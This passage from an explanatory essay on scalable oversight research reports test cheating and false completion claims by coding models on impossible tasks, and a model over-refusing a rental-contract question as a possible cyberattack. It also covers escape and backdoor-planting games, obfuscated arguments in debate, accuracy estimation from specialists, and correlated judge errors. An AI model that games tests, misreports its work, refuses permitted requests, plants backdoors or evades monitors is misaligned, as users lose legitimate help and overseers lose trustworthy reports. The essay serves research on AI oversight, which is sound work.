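Some of the games are also poor imitations of what they represent. In Wargames, both players send lists of planned actions to a narrator model, which writes the story and decides whether the AI escaped, so a Houdini only has to describe an escape convincingly, not carry one out. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models, so their higher win rate doesn't show that deception improves with capability. All the Houdinis were also instructed to misbehave, as in most of the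 experiments described earlier.

Researchers can check part of the extrapolation by fitting the lines to older models and predicting the ratings of newer ones. Accurate predictions would justify some confidence in extrapolating to the next generation of models. They would be much weaker evidence about systems beyond human ability, because the comparison would include no such systems.

### Does behaviour change above human level?

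Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, argued in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers' evidence comes from training models that are still below human level in many ways. Behaviour could shift suddenly once people no longer understand what the models are doing, and nobody can tell from the present evidence in which direction.

Irving's example was Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and it mostly did. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving attributes the opposite expectation, that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour will keep behaving well as developers scale it up, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The two discussed it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

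The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that Sparrow failed because it was a weak model, and that more capable models should generalise better. Irving accepted that they might, but thought that developers rely too much on this improvement. Irving had recently asked a Claude model about his rental contract, and it treated the question as a possible cyberattack. These anecdotes show that training can generalise badly in both old and new models, but not how often this would happen in the cases that matter most.

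Reed also pointed out that people have trained superhuman Go programs without disaster. Irving replied that a program trained only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent and then loses badly to strong ones. The same can happen when a model trains against a fixed judge. Unlike in the hardest oversight problems, anyone can discover a Go program's weakness by finding it a better opponent.

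Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records Yudkowsky saying he expected that current human institutions, or any much like them, could not align superintelligent systems. Irving indicated strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, even accurate tests on weaker systems would not be enough, because the institutions acting on the results would still be unable to align superintelligent ones. Developers need better evidence than today's models provide even if Irving is right that the problem is within reach.

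Irving told 80,000 Hours that there are at least three ways to get evidence about future systems. Researchers can study the most capable models available, which is mainly what AI companies do. They can design small experiments around a specific obstacle that they expect superintelligent systems to run into. Or they can describe such a system mathematically and try to prove that an oversight method would work on it. Irving said nobody can yet prove this for any method in use, even in a simplified setting. A proof would apply to real systems only as far as its mathematical description of them was accurate.

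### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

One such obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that nobody can efficiently find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020. Irving said in the interview that it first appeared in experiments Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes kept finding and fixing weaknesses in the rules until she found one she couldn't fix.

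A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument for the wrong answer, and neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point it out.

If an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, an honest debater who has no idea which one has a 1% chance of finding the flaw by challenging a single step. The judge sees steps that all look sound and an opponent who can't say what is wrong. Rejecting all such arguments wouldn't solve the problem, because a correct argument could meet the same vague objection. This kind of lie is easier to tell than to refute, while the case for debate assumes the opposite.

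Irving thinks any oversight method could run into this problem when applied to superintelligent systems. Even a very capable model may be better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence that would refute it. A critic would then have no flaw to report, and splitting the argument into parts would produce more parts than anyone could check.

Most of the experiments described so far were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the debates usually lasted about three rounds and a single quotation or test input could often settle the question. In an online comment, Irving wrote that oversight experiments since the original work have been too underpowered in various ways to detect it. He hoped to see more debate experiments with people and with datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. He also told 80,000 Hours that accuracy decays after a few turns in debates between AI systems,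 so longer debates between them are not yet a solution.

To build such a dataset, researchers need to know something that neither debater can find out. For example, they could multiply two large prime numbers and show the debaters only the result. The researchers would know its factors, but the debaters may have no practical way to find them. The researchers could then ask whether the number has a factor in a certain range, and see whether judges come to believe a long argument for the wrong answer. However, success on artificial number problems might not carry over to arguments about software or scientific evidence.

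### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes nobody can give the full answer, but people can still say something reliable about it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, which proposed asking specialists which answers are definitely wrong, shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from their replies. For a question with *K* options, the researchers need *K* specialists, each responsible for one option. They choose one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says no, the question goes into a set where one wrong option is known. If *e* is the share of questions in this set on which the model picks the option that the specialist ruled out, then:

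accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *e*

The formula works because the option ruled out is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. If a model answers 30% of four-option questions incorrectly, it will pick the ruled-out option on about 10% of all the questions. Researchers who observe that 10% rate can calculate the model's accuracy as 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. When a specialist says yes, the researchers know the correct answer, and they can combine these answers with those that only rule out an option to get a more precise estimate.

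Knowing one wrong option is less informative than knowing the right one. Matching the precision of *n* complete answers takes *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) rulings that identify a wrong option, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, about 386 rulings give the same precision as 100 complete answers.

Experimenters could test an oversight method by applying the same formula to judges' answers with and without AI help. If help reduced the rate at which judges chose ruled-out options from 10% to 8%, their estimated accuracy would rise from 70% to 76%. The formula triples any difference in that rate, including differences due to chance.

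#### When the ruled-out option isn't random

The formula can fail badly if specialists tend to rule out obviously wrong options. The model may never choose those options, and its estimated accuracy will be 100% even if its true accuracy is 70%. If specialists instead always rule out the wrong option that the model is most likely to choose, *e* could be as high as 30%, and the estimate would fall to 10%.

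Choosing the specialist at random prevents this only if every specialist answers every question. If a cardiologist skips the difficult cases, most of the remaining rulings will be on easy ones, and the estimate will probably be too high. Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. If specialists rule out the correct answer 5% of the time, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model with 70% accuracy will appear to have about 61%.

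The method also goes less far beyond human knowledge than it may seem to, because if each specialist can reliably judge one option, the researchers could ask all of them and find the correct answer by elimination. The formula saves a lot of expert time on problems that people could solve together. It doesn't help where no specialist can rule out any option, or where there is no fixed list of options, as with most software and research.

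### Consistency and agreement

A consistency check doesn't need an expert because it compares a judge's answers with each other. An AI judge might estimate a 70% chance that a program is safe and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it is unsafe. Those probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 130%, so the two estimates must be wrong by a total of at least 30 percentage points, whether or not the program is safe.

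Changes that should not affect a verdict can also expose errors without an answer key. In *OSReward*, showing judges different screenshots reversed 5–7% of their verdicts. One verdict in each reversed pair must have been wrong, so the judges' average error rate was at least 2.5–3.5%.

The true error rate may be far higher, because a judge can be consistently wrong. For example, a judge who approves every program never reverses a verdict. Consistency checks can show that a judge is unreliable, but passing them is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable. If developers rewarded consistency in training, a model could earn the reward by repeating the same mistake.

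Comparing different models' answers can expose mistakes that only one model makes, but models often make the same mistakes, which the comparison would miss. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. The researchers found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

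Shared mistakes can make an AI judge look more reliable even though it catches fewer errors. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and a judge answers them too and approves every answer that matches its own. Each gets ten questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will share about one, so they will agree on about 82 questions and the judge will catch about nine of the model's ten errors. If they share six mistakes, they will agree on 92 questions and the judge will catch only four errors. Someone who measured only agreement would therefore prefer the judge that catches fewer errors.

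Researchers can measure shared mistakes only on questions with known answers, so they have to assume that two models share errors to a similar degree on other questions. Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the trend, because when several capable models correctly answer a mislabelled question, they all appear to have made the same mistake. Developers can still use the measure to choose a judge whose known mistakes differ from those of the model it oversees, which is safer than choosing on accuracy alone.

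### Research with no answer key

Shared errors become more dangerous when developers combine many findings into one decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which AI agents help research whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research produces an overall estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming. The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the research agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

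Oversight is difficult to evaluate on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, so a panel of leading experts would probably have rejected the right answer. Later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity corrected this error. Alignment research may not get such a correction in time, because developers might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system.

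Combining evidence is one such task. The paper gives the example of ten studies that all suggest a new agent is safe but depend on the same theory of how agents behave. If each study has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that hides the problem from every study, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. A combined assessment that treated the errors as independent would be far too confident, even if the researchers behind each study were competent and honest about its uncertainty.

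Current oversight methods don't deal well with questions whose answers nobody can check. In debate, for example, a claim is supposed to follow logically from smaller claims that the judge can check. But in a safety assessment, the smaller claims are probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands, so a judge could assess each one correctly and still combine them wrongly.

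#### Experiments with a known outcome

The paper proposes two substitutes for research tasks that nobody can check. One is sandwiching on research tasks. The other is research completed after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results but the model wasn't trained on them. Non-experts could try to solve such a problem with AI agents, using different ways of dividing and reviewing the work, and the experimenters would compare their conclusions with the actual results. The experimenters could also give agents the notes, code and meeting records from an unfinished stage of the project, ask them to continue it, and compare their work with that of human researchers.

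Completed research has an advantage over sandwiching because nobody knew the answer when the project began. It includes the uncertain decisions that an exam question leaves out. But projects that ended in confusion are harder to score than those with a clear result, so a test set would probably leave out the hardest cases. Some accepted results will also be wrong. Each new model is trained on more past research, which leaves fewer projects to test it on. The paper suggests using weaker models with earlier training data for some of these experiments, but the results must then be extrapolated further to future systems.

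Another proposal is to instruct one agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a team of people and AI agents looks for them. This would show which review methods catch which errors. However, the hidden errors may be easier to recognise than those an agent makes by accident. The paper's example of an accidental error is an agent saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

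Impossible tasks provide a more limited ground truth, because any claim to have completed one is false. According to company reports that the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Experimenters could measure how often an oversight method catches these false claims without knowing how to do the task. They would also have to include tasks that can be completed, as in any test of a judge.

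The paper proposes testing how well agents combine related evidence by having them predict sets of events that depend on one another. The outcomes provide the ground truth, so no expert has to judge the agents' reasoning. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of such outcomes, but the developers of a dangerous system may have only one outcome to learn from.
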